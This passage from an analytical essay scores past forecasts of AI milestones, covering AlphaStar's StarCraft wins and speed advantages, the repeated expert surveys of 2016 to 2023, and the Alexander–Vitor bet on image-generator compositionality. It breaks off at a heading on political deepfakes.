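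Irpan's forecast was therefore at least two years too late and Churchill's more than three. The Metaculus median was six and a half months too late, and the actual date fell five days before the start of the middle half of the community's forecast distribution. The community's baseline score was +22.5, better than the 0 it would have earned by spreading its probability evenly over all the dates the question allowed. But this was the final forecast, made after years of public progress reports from DeepMind, so it is weak evidence of how well the community could forecast in 2016 or 2017.

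Brundage's date was almost exactly right, although he had no trend to extrapolate. He wrote that he chose the forecast partly because he found it plausible and partly because it was more interesting than some of the others. He later turned it into a bet. The matches were announced 24 days into 2019, so the bet's outcome could depend on whether the deadline applied to the matches or to their announcement. His Brier score is 0.25 under either reading.

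### Speed and the camera

Whether the December matches were an "impressive defeat" depends on how much physical advantages helped AlphaStar. AlphaStar played on a single map, and both sides used the Protoss, one of the game's three races. TLO normally plays a different race. MaNa specializes in Protoss and, according to *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020), seems to have finished 13th in one of the main professional circuits of 2018.

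AlphaStar could also see everything its units could see across the whole map, while a human has to move a camera and sees about one screen at a time. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that the program averaged about 280 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa, but it could act much faster in short bursts. The tightest limit that Irpan (2019) lists was 600 actions per minute over five seconds, so the program could take all 50 allowed actions in one second, a rate of 3,000 per minute. Viewers spotted bursts of 900 and even 1,500 actions per minute.

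DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions, not by clicking faster. Korzekwa checked this by reviewing recordings of the games. In the second game against the human player MaNa, MaNa had the higher peak speed over five seconds (615 actions per minute against AlphaStar's 495). But MaNa reached that peak early in the game by switching rapidly between groups of workers and buildings, which achieved very little, while AlphaStar's peaks came during battles.

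Korzekwa then compared speeds during combat. In 15 recorded games between professionals, combat speed mostly peaked between 200 and 350 actions per minute, and he found no clear case above 450. In AlphaStar's five wins against MaNa, its speed over its fastest five seconds of combat was never much below 500, and it wasted none of those actions. Korzekwa thought the program had probably won through speed, but warned that the comparison depended on his judgment of which actions belonged to combat.

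On the day of the announcement, MaNa played a live game against a version of AlphaStar that had to move the in-game camera, and won by exploiting an obvious weakness in how it handled its units. That version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the ones that had beaten him, so its loss doesn't show how much the camera mattered.

### The test on the public ladder

DeepMind ran a stricter test in the summer of 2019. AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's European servers, against people who had agreed that they might face it but did not know when. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the conditions:

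| | December 2018 | Summer 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | two professionals | whoever the matching system chose |
| Races | Protoss only | all three |
| Maps | one | chosen by the matching system |
| View | everything its units could see | through a camera |
| Speed limit over five seconds | 50 actions | 22 actions, not counting duplicates |
| Training | up to 14 days | 44 days |
| Result | won 10 of 10 | won 61 of 90 with the final version |

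The two speed limits are not exactly comparable, because the game and the researchers count actions differently, but the second was clearly tighter. In recordings from players who believed they had played against AlphaStar, Korzekwa found peaks of no more than 380 actions per minute, all outside combat.

The final version of AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and Vinyals and colleagues put it above 99.8% of ranked players. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* ranks it in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in the region, or roughly the top 135. It also says that AlphaStar could not beat the best player in the world, although DeepMind considered the challenge complete. Churchill called it the strongest StarCraft program so far but "not yet even close" to a world champion's level.

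The ladder test may also have overstated AlphaStar's strength, because its opponents were anonymous and kept changing, which gave them little chance to study its habits. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how well the program would perform against someone who played it repeatedly. MaNa had found a weakness by his sixth game against AlphaStar.

If a win counts only when the program plays at roughly human speed and through a camera, AlphaStar first beat professionals in the summer of 2019, in single games on the ladder rather than in matches. By this standard, the Metaculus median of 8 August was nearly perfect, Brundage's deadline was more than six months too early, and Irpan's and Churchill's forecasts were still too late.

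### Forecasts made after the first win

The December matches changed expectations. In February 2019, Irpan predicted that within a year AlphaStar could beat any professional in a best-of-five match, with any races and on any maps, if the only new restriction was losing its view of the whole map. He put the chance above 50% even if DeepMind also limited its bursts of speed.

He reasoned from experience that programs that learn by trial and error tend either to fail completely or to become very good once they have enough computing power. DeepMind had needed almost three years to produce a version that could beat TLO, but only seven more days of training to produce one that could beat MaNa, so a year seemed ample to him.

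In July, when the game's publisher announced the ladder test, Irpan went further, saying he expected AlphaStar to beat everyone in blind games "by this point". In late 2019 he reviewed both forecasts in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (Irpan) and called the July one "rather decidedly wrong". He had taken news of the test as a sign that the program was already unbeatable, because DeepMind had a history of announcing results only when it was very confident in them. He now suspected that DeepMind had announced the test partly for legal reasons, and that it had been confident only that the program was worth testing.

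The superforecaster who gave AlphaGo a 5% chance in 2016 had made the opposite mistake and read too little into DeepMind's plans. A lab's announcement is evidence about its private results, but the strength of that evidence depends on why the lab made the announcement. DeepMind chose to make the match against Lee a public event, whereas a lab that tests a system on a public server has to tell the players.

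The February forecast that assumed no speed limit can't be scored, because DeepMind added one. Irpan said his probability for the version with a limit had been perhaps 55% and had fallen to about 45% by late 2019. Nobody had shown by February 2020 that AlphaStar could beat every professional, so the Brier score is 0.30 for the 55% forecast and 0.20 for the 45% forecast.

In early 2019 Korzekwa asked 20 friends, colleagues and members of a Facebook group whether they had expected AlphaStar's level of play by then. Eight said they had expected it around that time, seven later and one sooner, while four had had no expectation. This suggests that AlphaStar was not a great surprise, but people may misremember what they expected once they know the result.

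He also asked how long it would take for a program that saw only the screen and played at human speed to be "very clearly better than the best humans". The median answer was two years, or early 2021. When judges graded the 2016 survey in 2023, they knew of no program that had met even that survey's easier StarCraft condition.

### First wins and reliable superiority

| Forecast | Made | Date forecast | Actual date | Timing error (years) | Expected wait / actual wait |
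|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan, program beats a professional | March 2016 | 2021–2026 | December 2018 | +2 to +7 | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| Brundage, program beats a professional | January 2017 | end of 2018 | December 2018 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Churchill, program beats a human | August 2017 | 2022 | December 2018 | about +3.5 | 3.7 |
| Metaculus, impressive defeat of a professional | final forecast | August 2019 | January 2019 | +0.5 | not known |
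| Irpan, program beats any professional despite a speed limit | February 2019 | about February 2020 | not by mid-2023 | −3 or worse | under 0.3 |
| Korzekwa's respondents, program clearly better than the best humans | early 2019 | early 2021 | not by mid-2023 | −2 or worse | under 0.5 |

Most StarCraft forecasts put the first win over a professional too late, while the forecasts of clear superiority were too early. Irpan made both mistakes within three years. He suggested that chess and Go had misled people, because a program can become superhuman at those games only by finding better moves. In StarCraft, it can also win by executing ordinary moves extremely well, which is enough to beat many professionals even if its strategy is no better than theirs.

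The forecasters also had few earlier games to learn from. Chess computers took most of a decade to go from beating grandmasters to beating the world champion, but AlphaGo went from beating its first professional to beating the top-ranked player in 19 months. People who expected progress in StarCraft to follow the same path as Go were too optimistic.

DeepMind's priorities may also explain the missing milestone better than the difficulty of the game does. Irpan gave 45% on the assumption that DeepMind would keep working on AlphaStar, but the company declared the challenge complete while perhaps a hundred or so Europeans were still at or above the program's level. Forecasting the first win only required judging how fast a motivated lab would progress, while forecasting clear superiority also required judging whether the lab would continue after its headline result.

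## The researcher surveys repeated in 2019, 2022 and 2023

Researchers repeated the 2016 survey three times in the next seven years. The repeats show how experts revised their predicted dates as the earlier dates arrived. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran the 2019 round. Grace's team ran the 2022 and 2023 rounds and reported them in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues).

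| Survey | Who received it | Invitations | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | authors at two conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2019 | authors at the same two | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| 2022 | a random half of the authors at the same two | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | authors at six conferences and journals | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |

The 2022 and 2023 surveys kept all 32 tasks from 2016, including the eight about games and the three about images or video, whether or not AI had already done them. The 2023 survey added seven more, such as building a website that takes payments, but none about games, images or video. It also collected about 250 answers per task, compared with about 40 in 2016.

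The 2019 survey is of little use for tracking changes in researchers' predictions. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Zhang's team reworded or altered many questions, so much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with the other rounds. If the predicted date for a task differed between 2016 and 2019, the cause could be the new wording rather than a change of opinion.

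### Forecasts for milestones already reached

In 2022 the median respondent expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. The judges who graded the surveys with Alexander in 2023 thought Pluribus had met that milestone in 2019, the year the 2016 respondents had predicted. Respondents in 2022 also expected AI to group images of unfamiliar objects in 2025, which the judges thought it had done in 2021. By the judges' dates, these forecasts were eight and four years too late, and respondents could have looked up both results when they were surveyed.

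Perhaps the questions confused people, since someone who sees a task AI has already done on a list of future milestones may assume the question means something harder. A strict reader could also object that Pluribus beat small tables of professionals, not a tournament field of thousands.

Alexander tested the first excuse with tasks that AI had not yet done when the survey closed in August 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later, and the judges ruled that it met five more milestones. The experts had expected these to take between four and ten years, including nine for explaining a program's moves in a game. By the survey's definition, all five were already feasible when the experts answered, so the right answer was "now". The experts' dates were therefore much too late even when the question contained no trick.

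Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none that came later. The count could not have favored the experts, because he graded the forecasts in 2023 and the earliest median date on the list was 2024. Any task that AI had done by 2023 therefore had to count as early.

His other figure is better evidence. The experts had given less than a 10% chance that AI would do eight of the nine tasks so soon. If they had been well calibrated, this should have happened for at most about three of the 32 tasks. Each of the eight forecasts has a Brier score above 0.81, so the average across all 32 in mid-2023 was at least 0.20, even if the experts were perfect on the other 24. That is a poor score for a forecast only a year ahead, when most of the tasks were still undone and a low probability was usually right.

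The experts also did poorly at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks. Alexander put the correlation between the expected and actual order at about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The experts expected Angry Birds to come first, in 2024. The correlation is a rough measure because only nine tasks were done by 2023, but it gives no reason to trust the experts' ranking.

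### A fixed date or a fixed distance?

Alexander suspected that many experts who answered "six years" were expressing that a problem is hard but not hopeless, not predicting a specific year, and would give the same answer in any year. He compares this to Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away.

The two surveys were six years apart, so they can test whether experts have in mind a particular year or a number of years from the survey. Experts thinking of a particular year should keep the same date unless they learn something new, while those thinking of a number of years should give a date six years later. The median move across the 32 tasks was three years, halfway between the two.

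The expected date for StarCraft moved back four years, from 2021 in the 2016 survey to 2025 in the 2022 survey, so the expected wait fell from five years to three. Alexander gives the first date as 2020, which would make the move five years, but the published 2016 median was a wait of five years, which points to 2021. The date for Go with few games moved back seven and a half years, from 2024.5 to 2032, so the expected wait was longer in 2022 than in 2016.

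The halfway result is partly due to round numbers. The expected dates for eight of the 32 tasks moved by exactly one year, and in all eight cases the expected wait had dropped from ten years to five. The dates for another five tasks moved by exactly six years because the expected wait stayed at five or ten years. Only two tasks had dates that moved by three years.

Forecasters can be right to postpone a predicted date. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has the same chance of happening every year, with a median wait of five years. If it has not happened after five years, the median wait is still five years, so the forecaster should postpone the predicted date by five years, even without other new information.

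It is possible to work out how far the dates should have moved for this reason alone. For StarCraft, the 2016 medians were 10% at two years, 50% at five and 90% at ten. If the probability rises evenly between those points, it reaches 58% after six years. The remaining 42% belongs to later dates, and half of it is used up when the total reaches 79%:

5 + 5 × (79 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 8.6 years

This gives a new date of about 2025, the same as the 2022 respondents gave. The table repeats the calculation for the other tasks. It leaves out poker and grouping because AI had already done them, and Angry Birds because the 2016 answers do not extend past the 90% point.

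| Task | 2016 date | 2016 date, adjusted for no success by 2022 | 2022 date |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 2021 | 2025 | 2025 |
| All Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Half of Atari games, after 20 minutes of play | 2021 | 2025 | 2027 |
| Go with few games | 2024.5 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Explaining moves | 2026 | 2027 | 2031 |
| Random game | 2026 | 2027 | 2032 |
| One-shot labeling | 2024 | 2028 | 2027 |
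| New camera angle | 2026 | 2028 | 2027 |

The passage of time explains all of the change for StarCraft and a little over half of it for Go. For four of the game tasks, the 2022 respondents were two to five years more pessimistic than expected after adjusting for the passage of time. The calculation treats the medians as one person's beliefs, but only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016.

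The extra pessimism may have been justified if progress on these games had stalled. Levermore found that progress on games had been slower than the 2016 experts expected, and DeepMind had stopped trying to improve AlphaStar after its test on the public ladder. The changes in the forecasts also fit this explanation, since the median change was 5.5 years for the eight game tasks but only 1.5 years for the other 24.

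Experts who were following progress in games closely would not have moved the poker date from 2019 to 2027. The survey also asked what a leading lab could do if it chose, so a loss of interest among the labs was not in itself a reason to choose a later date. The best guess is that experts reacted to slow public progress in some games, but also filled gaps in their knowledge with a round number of years.

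### What changed in 2023

The 2023 survey took place in October, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. Compared with 2022, the predicted dates were earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, and on average they were one year earlier. But Grace and colleagues also compared 18 tasks with the 2016 results, and 15 of them still had later dates than in 2016.

Forecasts for the games changed less than one might expect after such an eventful year. The table shows how the expected wait for a 50% chance of success changed among respondents who gave dates, using averages that leave out the most extreme answers. About 1.2 years passed between the surveys, so the wait would have shrunk by that much if experts had not changed their predicted dates.

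| Task | 2022 date | Change in expected wait by 2023 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Random game | 2032 | −2.4 |
| New camera angle | 2027 | −1.9 |
| Explaining moves | 2031 | −1.8 |
| Half of Atari games | 2027 | −1.6 |
| Go with few games | 2032 | −1.6 |
| One-shot labeling | 2027 | −1.2 |
| Poker | 2027 | −1.0 |
| Grouping | 2025 | −0.2 |
| Angry Birds | 2024 | −0.2 |
| All Atari games | 2027 | +0.4 |
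| StarCraft | 2025 | +0.5 |

Only the change for the new camera angle is statistically significant. With eleven tasks, the chance of at least one significant result is roughly 40% even if no opinions changed. The all-Atari figure is especially doubtful because the 2023 survey added four new conferences and journals. Forecasts from researchers who published in them differed from the original group's by about 4.5 years on that task, but by about half a year or less on the other ten.

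Few of these forecasts can be scored yet. The 2022 survey gave a date of 2024 for Angry Birds, but no published result shows a program beating the best players, so that forecast was at least two years too early. The expected wait changed little in the 2023 survey, which suggests a date of about 2025, and that has also passed. Experts have now given dates for this game in three surveys, and AI had not beaten the best players by any of those dates. The 2022 survey's date for StarCraft has passed too. If no program has met the survey's condition for StarCraft by December 2026, that forecast will have been more than a year too early.

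The forecasts for poker and grouping were wrong in the other direction. The 2023 respondents shortened the expected wait for poker by only about a year, roughly the time that had passed, so they still placed it around 2027. The expected date for grouping moved from 2025 to about 2026, even further from the year when the judges thought AI had done it.

Grace's team ran another round in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys described that round's results as "coming soon". The *FAQ* also calls the forecasts rough estimates and says there is little reason to think they are highly reliable.

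### How the wording changes the answer

As in 2016, Grace's team asked half of the respondents in the later surveys for dates and the other half for probabilities. Those asked for probabilities were again more pessimistic in both 2022 and 2023.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows the size of the effect with a question about when machines could do the job of a shop assistant. In the 2023 survey, respondents who were asked for the chance by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Another group was asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and about 85% of them named 2043 or earlier. If the two groups' answers had been consistent, only about half would have done so.

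The gap was also large for the survey's most general question, when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, respondents randomly assigned to give dates put the 50% point 17 years away, while those assigned to give probabilities put it 34 years away. If the milestone came 25 years after the survey, the first group would be eight years too early and the second nine years too late.

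Replacing "tasks" with "occupations" made an even bigger difference. The combined date was 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. Careful answers to the two questions should be similar, because an occupation is made up of tasks. But the question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs, which may have led people to think of more obstacles.

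Nobody has established why the wording matters so much. Alexander thinks most respondents have no settled view and make up an answer on the spot, so they take hints from the question. If they see a list of periods that runs to 50 years, they may assume that 50 years is a reasonable time to wait. The surveys were also quick, with a median time of about 16 minutes in 2023 for questions on many subjects.

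The headline dates don't show this disagreement, because Grace's team averages the curves fitted to both groups' answers. Adamczewski found that using a different type of curve hardly changed the result, but that taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean often did. The choice of which answers to combine can also move a date, as it did by about nine years for Go with few games in 2016. A reader who compared one group's date from 2016 with a combined date from a later survey could mistake a difference in method for a change of opinion.

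## The bet on whether image generators could follow complex prompts, 2022 to 2025

A bet from June 2022 had much more exact terms than the researcher surveys, in which the wording of a question could move the predicted date by years. The bet specified five prompts (the text descriptions a user gives an image generator), a date and a named judge. People still argued for more than two years about whether AI had met the terms.

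### What DALL-E 2 got wrong

In the spring of 2022, OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, could draw attractive pictures of almost anything, but when a prompt described several things, it often attached a property to the wrong one. If a prompt described an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, DALL-E 2 might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI systems, asked it for a red cat sitting on a blue dog beside a purple lake, with a black pig flying overhead. None of the pictures had a blue dog or a flying pig, and only one of the cats was red.

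Researchers use the term "compositionality" for the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. DALL-E 2 drew most of the things a prompt mentioned but combined them in whatever way was most typical, as if word order didn't matter.

Scott Alexander described the problem on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, at the end of May 2022. He wanted designs for stained-glass windows, including one of a woman in a library and a raven with a key in its mouth. DALL-E 2 tended to draw a library with a window in it, and left out the key. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, and expected them "to go away with a few months of future research".

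### The terms of the bet

A commenter called Vitor replied that the failures came from the lack of "an actual internal world model" and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence.

The two settled the terms in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander first offered to bet $100 that an AI would draw the woman with the raven before 2025. Vitor asked for a broader test, in which the AI had to succeed on three of five prompts of similar complexity. They agreed to try these five on 1 June 2025, using the best image generator of the time, which Alexander would choose:

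- **Raven:** stained glass of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- **Cat:** an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat wearing a top hat
- **Llama:** digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- **Fox:** a 3D render of an astronaut in space, holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- **Farmer:** pixel art of a farmer holding a red basketball in a cathedral

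The generator would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one image showed the scene correctly in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge any disagreement. If neither bettor could get access to the best model and its public demonstrations did not settle the matter, nobody would pay.

Surge AI's 2022 article puts Alexander's possible winnings at $3,000, but the original exchange and his final account, *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Astral Codex Ten), both give the stake as $100.

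The terms were strict about each image but lenient about reliability. If a generator gets a prompt right with probability s on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one correct image in ten is

1 − (1 − s)¹⁰

With s = 7%, the chance of passing is 52%, so a generator that got a prompt wrong 93% of the time would still pass it more often than not.

### A win claimed after three months

In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (Astral Codex Ten, September 2022), Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had passed the cat, llama and farmer prompts. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so the prompts used robots instead. By his count, another Google model, Parti, passed two prompts and got a third right only on the 11th image, while DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion passed none. He added that Google had announced Imagen in May, so AI had probably reached this level before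 he made the bet.

Many readers disagreed about the images, so Surge AI asked ten of its raters to judge them. Nine accepted the best cat picture. The raters split five to five on the best llama picture, because some thought the object near the tail was a globe. No rater thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. Only the cat prompt clearly passed, and counting the llama would bring the total to two.

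The company also showed raters the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned lipstick, a bell on a tail, a farmer or a cathedral. This check is useful because people who know what a picture should contain can find it in a few ambiguous pixels. In another test, 20 raters compared pictures from Imagen and DALL-E 2 without knowing which model had made them. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, a much smaller improvement than Alexander had seen.

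Alexander withdrew his claim. He apologized to Vitor and accepted that most raters saw one or two matches instead of three, in a note reprinted on *Edwin Chen*, a page in an archive of Alexander's blog.

### One image short in January 2024

*DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) describes a test of two newer generators that Surge AI ran in January 2024. Edwin Chen, who runs the company, collected ten images per prompt from each generator, and five raters judged them. All 50 of Midjourney's images failed. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 passed two prompts, with nine correct images of the cat and two of the farmer. It produced no correct images for the other three prompts, but two of its fox pictures came close.

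In one DALL-E 3 image, the fox had red lipstick but seemed to be floating in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but the red mark at its mouth might not have been lipstick. Chen showed both images to people who write image prompts for a living, without telling them the prompt. They described the first fox as floating and saw the red mark in the second image as a tongue or a cherry. DALL-E 3 never clearly showed the lipstick and the astronaut holding the fox in the same image, so the fox prompt failed and the score stayed at two.

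Chen's strictness was reasonable, since the terms required every detail to be correct. But he also made a close call in Alexander's favor when he passed the farmer prompt, admitting that even the red basketballs "could have been more obviously red". DALL-E 3 would have scored three out of five if he had been slightly more generous about the fox, or one if he had been slightly stricter about the ball.

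The wording of the prompts was also ambiguous. "Looking at a cat wearing a top hat" could mean that the man is wearing the hat. Most raters thought the cat was wearing it, and Chen graded the images that way.

| Date | Generator | Judge | Cat | Farmer | Llama | Fox | Raven | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | no | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
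| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | yes | no | split | no | no | 1 |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Surge AI | no | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | yes | yes | no | no | no | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |

### What the crowds expected for 2023

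Chen's test in January 2024 also settled a public forecasting question. One of the 50 questions in Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022) was whether an image generator would meet the terms of the bet during 2023, to Chen's satisfaction.

The answer to *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) was no, but the community prediction from 85 forecasters on Metaculus was 90%. Manifold's *ACX Bot*, which lists the same contest's questions as markets, shows a price of 62% from 187 traders.

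| Forecast | Probability | Brier score | Log score | Brier score if Chen had passed the fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 90% | 0.81 | −2.30 | 0.01 |
| Manifold | 62% | 0.38 | −0.97 | 0.14 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.25 |

Both crowds did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, and Metaculus did much worse. The last column shows how much these results depended on one judgment about one picture. If Chen had accepted either of the near misses, the Metaculus forecast would have looked excellent.

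These are final forecasts, so they are weak evidence of what people expected when the contest opened in December 2022. By the end of 2023, DALL-E 3 was public, and anyone with access could try the five prompts. The remaining uncertainty was largely about how strictly Chen would grade. He had rejected two of Alexander's three claimed successes in 2022, which was a good reason to forecast below 90%. Some Manifold users were furious at the verdict, which suggests they had been forecasting whether the pictures would meet their own standards rather than Chen's.

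Metaculus gives the community a peer score of +3.2 on this question. A peer score compares a forecast with other participants' forecasts, so it can be positive even when almost everyone was wrong.

### How Alexander won

Google's Imagen 3 may have met the terms in late 2024. One person told Alexander that it had passed in September, but that person had not published the images. Alexander gave another person's images from December three out of five, because the raven picture was not stained glass and he saw no lipstick on the fox. A later commenter on his blog thought Imagen 3 got everything right except the raven. Either score would have met the terms, but Chen did not reply to Alexander's request for a ruling. Alexander's score is weak evidence, because he had a stake in the result and had graded too generously in 2022.

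In the test on 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's GPT-4o image generator got all five prompts right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. OpenAI had announced the model in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) on 25 March and began offering it to users that day, though Alexander wrote that it came out in May. OpenAI wrote that the model could handle 10 to 20 objects in one image, while other systems struggled with five to eight, and that it tied objects more tightly to their properties.

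If the March version was as good as the June one, AI met the terms by late March 2025, about 34 months after the bet and two months before the deadline. If Alexander graded Imagen 3 correctly, AI met them in December 2024 or earlier.

### Scoring Alexander's forecasts

The bet was at even money, so Alexander's Brier score is at most 0.25 and Vitor's is at least 0.25, the same limits as for Levy and McCarthy. Vitor's stronger claim, that the problem was as hard as general intelligence, was wrong about these five prompts, though Vitor could still argue that passing them was not "truly solving" the problem.

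Alexander's remark about "a few months" was much less accurate. In the table, "a few months" means six months, and the actual date is the release of GPT-4o's image generator.

| Forecast | Date forecast | Timing error (years) | Expected wait / actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A few months of future research" | November 2022 | −2.3 | 0.2 |
| First offer, the raven prompt | end of 2024 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
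| Final bet, three of five prompts | 1 June 2025 | +0.2 | 1.1 |

Using December 2024 instead would reduce the first error only to about −2 years. In Alexander's defense, the remark was a guess at the end of a post about stained glass, and it referred to research, which can be ahead of what the public can use. But he had suggested that some of the larger models might already have solved the problem, and when he tried Imagen, the raters passed it on only one prompt.

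He also became much more careful when money was involved. Within days of writing "a few months", he offered a deadline two and a half years away, and the final bet allowed three years. He won, but he needed most of that time, and his win alone doesn't show that his first estimate was too short by a factor of about five.

The changes Vitor asked for may have saved Alexander from losing the bet. Alexander's first offer covered only the raven scene, which turned out to be the hardest of the five. No known test produced a correct image of it before 2025. The first offer did not limit the number of attempts, so a patient user might have produced one in time, but on the public record Alexander would have missed the offer's deadline by about three months.

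### Does passing five prompts show compositionality?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, accepted that Alexander had won the bet. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he objected to the larger conclusion that AI had "mastered" compositionality.

One of his reasons is that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them, or on similar pictures made for the purpose, without solving the general problem. He also argues that a few successes reveal little about how a system works, since different mechanisms can produce the same picture.

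The small number of prompts is a serious limitation. A generator that could draw only 55% of prompts of this kind would still get all five right about once in 20 tests, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Alexander's result makes it likely that GPT-4o could handle most such prompts, but it can't rule out a fairly high failure rate.

Training on Alexander's five prompts probably does not fully explain GPT-4o's success, because the model also improved on other prompts. Marcus himself found that it could draw a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave the free version of ChatGPT altered versions of two prompts that Marcus had used against image generators in 2022, and it correctly drew a stack of colored blocks and a horse riding a cowboy. These were informal tests of a few pictures, but the results are hard to explain if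 the model had only memorized answers to Alexander's prompts.

Marcus also found prompts that GPT-4o could not follow. One asked for five characters lined up on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. The model failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. He predicted that clear failures of this kind would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The prediction will be difficult to score because he did not specify how much searching would count as easy.

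Alexander was more cautious in 2022 than in 2025. When he first claimed to have won, he wrote that he did not think Imagen had fully mastered compositionality, and that its results were only "some evidence" that ordinary progress would be enough. He stood by this in *Open Thread 242* and agreed that Marcus had made useful points about how sure anyone should be after five examples. He opened his 2025 post by saying the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality", which is more than its terms required.

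His main argument was that critics had repeatedly named tasks that a pattern-matcher could never do without real understanding, and that better pattern-matchers had then done them. He thinks understanding consists of matching sufficiently deep patterns, so these systems differ from people only in degree. The outcome of the bet is evidence against the claim that such prompts needed an entirely new approach, but it doesn't show that the same kind of progress will continue until no such tasks remain.

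Alexander also reported a prompt that GPT-4o did not get quite right. He had asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. He compared the model to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected the problem to go away when models could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue.

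Failures on long prompts would be common even if a model understood every part. A model that gets each detail right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will complete a prompt with five details 77% of the time and one with fifteen details only 46% of the time. But this can't fully explain Marcus's examples, because most of the errors he described were toward the ordinary number of arms, heads and wheels, as if the model were defaulting to what such things usually look like. DALL-E 2 had the same tendency in 2022, though with much simpler scenes.

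### Harder prompts in 2026

Newer generators can follow some prompts that are much harder than the five in the bet. In April 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer who tests AI models by asking them to draw a pelican on a bicycle, shared a picture that another user had made with OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0. The prompt asked for a horse riding an astronaut who was riding a pelican that was riding a bicycle, and the model put all four in the right order. In 2022, a horse riding an astronaut was one of Marcus's standard examples of what image generators got wrong.

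The model also gave the astronaut gripping toes and added an unrequested road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". Under the terms of Alexander's bet, a judge would have to decide whether such additions made the scene incorrect.

A single picture chosen for sharing can show that a generator is able to draw a given scene, but not how often it succeeds. Measuring its success rate would require many prompts that developers had not seen, a fixed number of attempts, and raters who did not know which model made each picture. In 2024, Surge AI offered to help build such a test.

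## Forecasts about generated video, 2016 to 2026

In 2016, six years before Alexander's bet on image prompts, Metaculus users forecast realistic AI output in three questions. The answer to all three was no. The community's final forecast was 63% for *A is in the I of the beholder #1* ("Wait, is this video for ..."), 41% for *A is in the I of the beholder #2* ("Wow this AI is very ...") and 48% for *A is in the I of the beholder #3* ("it's beAIutiful!").

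Only the first subtitle mentions video, and the subtitles alone don't identify a milestone, so these shouldn't be counted as three failed forecasts about film. The probabilities imply about 1.5 successes, and there were none. If the questions were independent and the forecasts perfectly calibrated, the chance of no successes would be 11%, so the three results are only mild evidence that forecasters were too optimistic.

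Generated video was crude at the time. Scientific American described a system with two competing neural networks, one that made clips and one that tried to spot the fakes. The clips lasted 1 to 1.5 seconds and measured 64 by 64 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon. Paid raters asked to pick out the real videos chose the generated ones 20% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell the difference.

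### Political deepfakes

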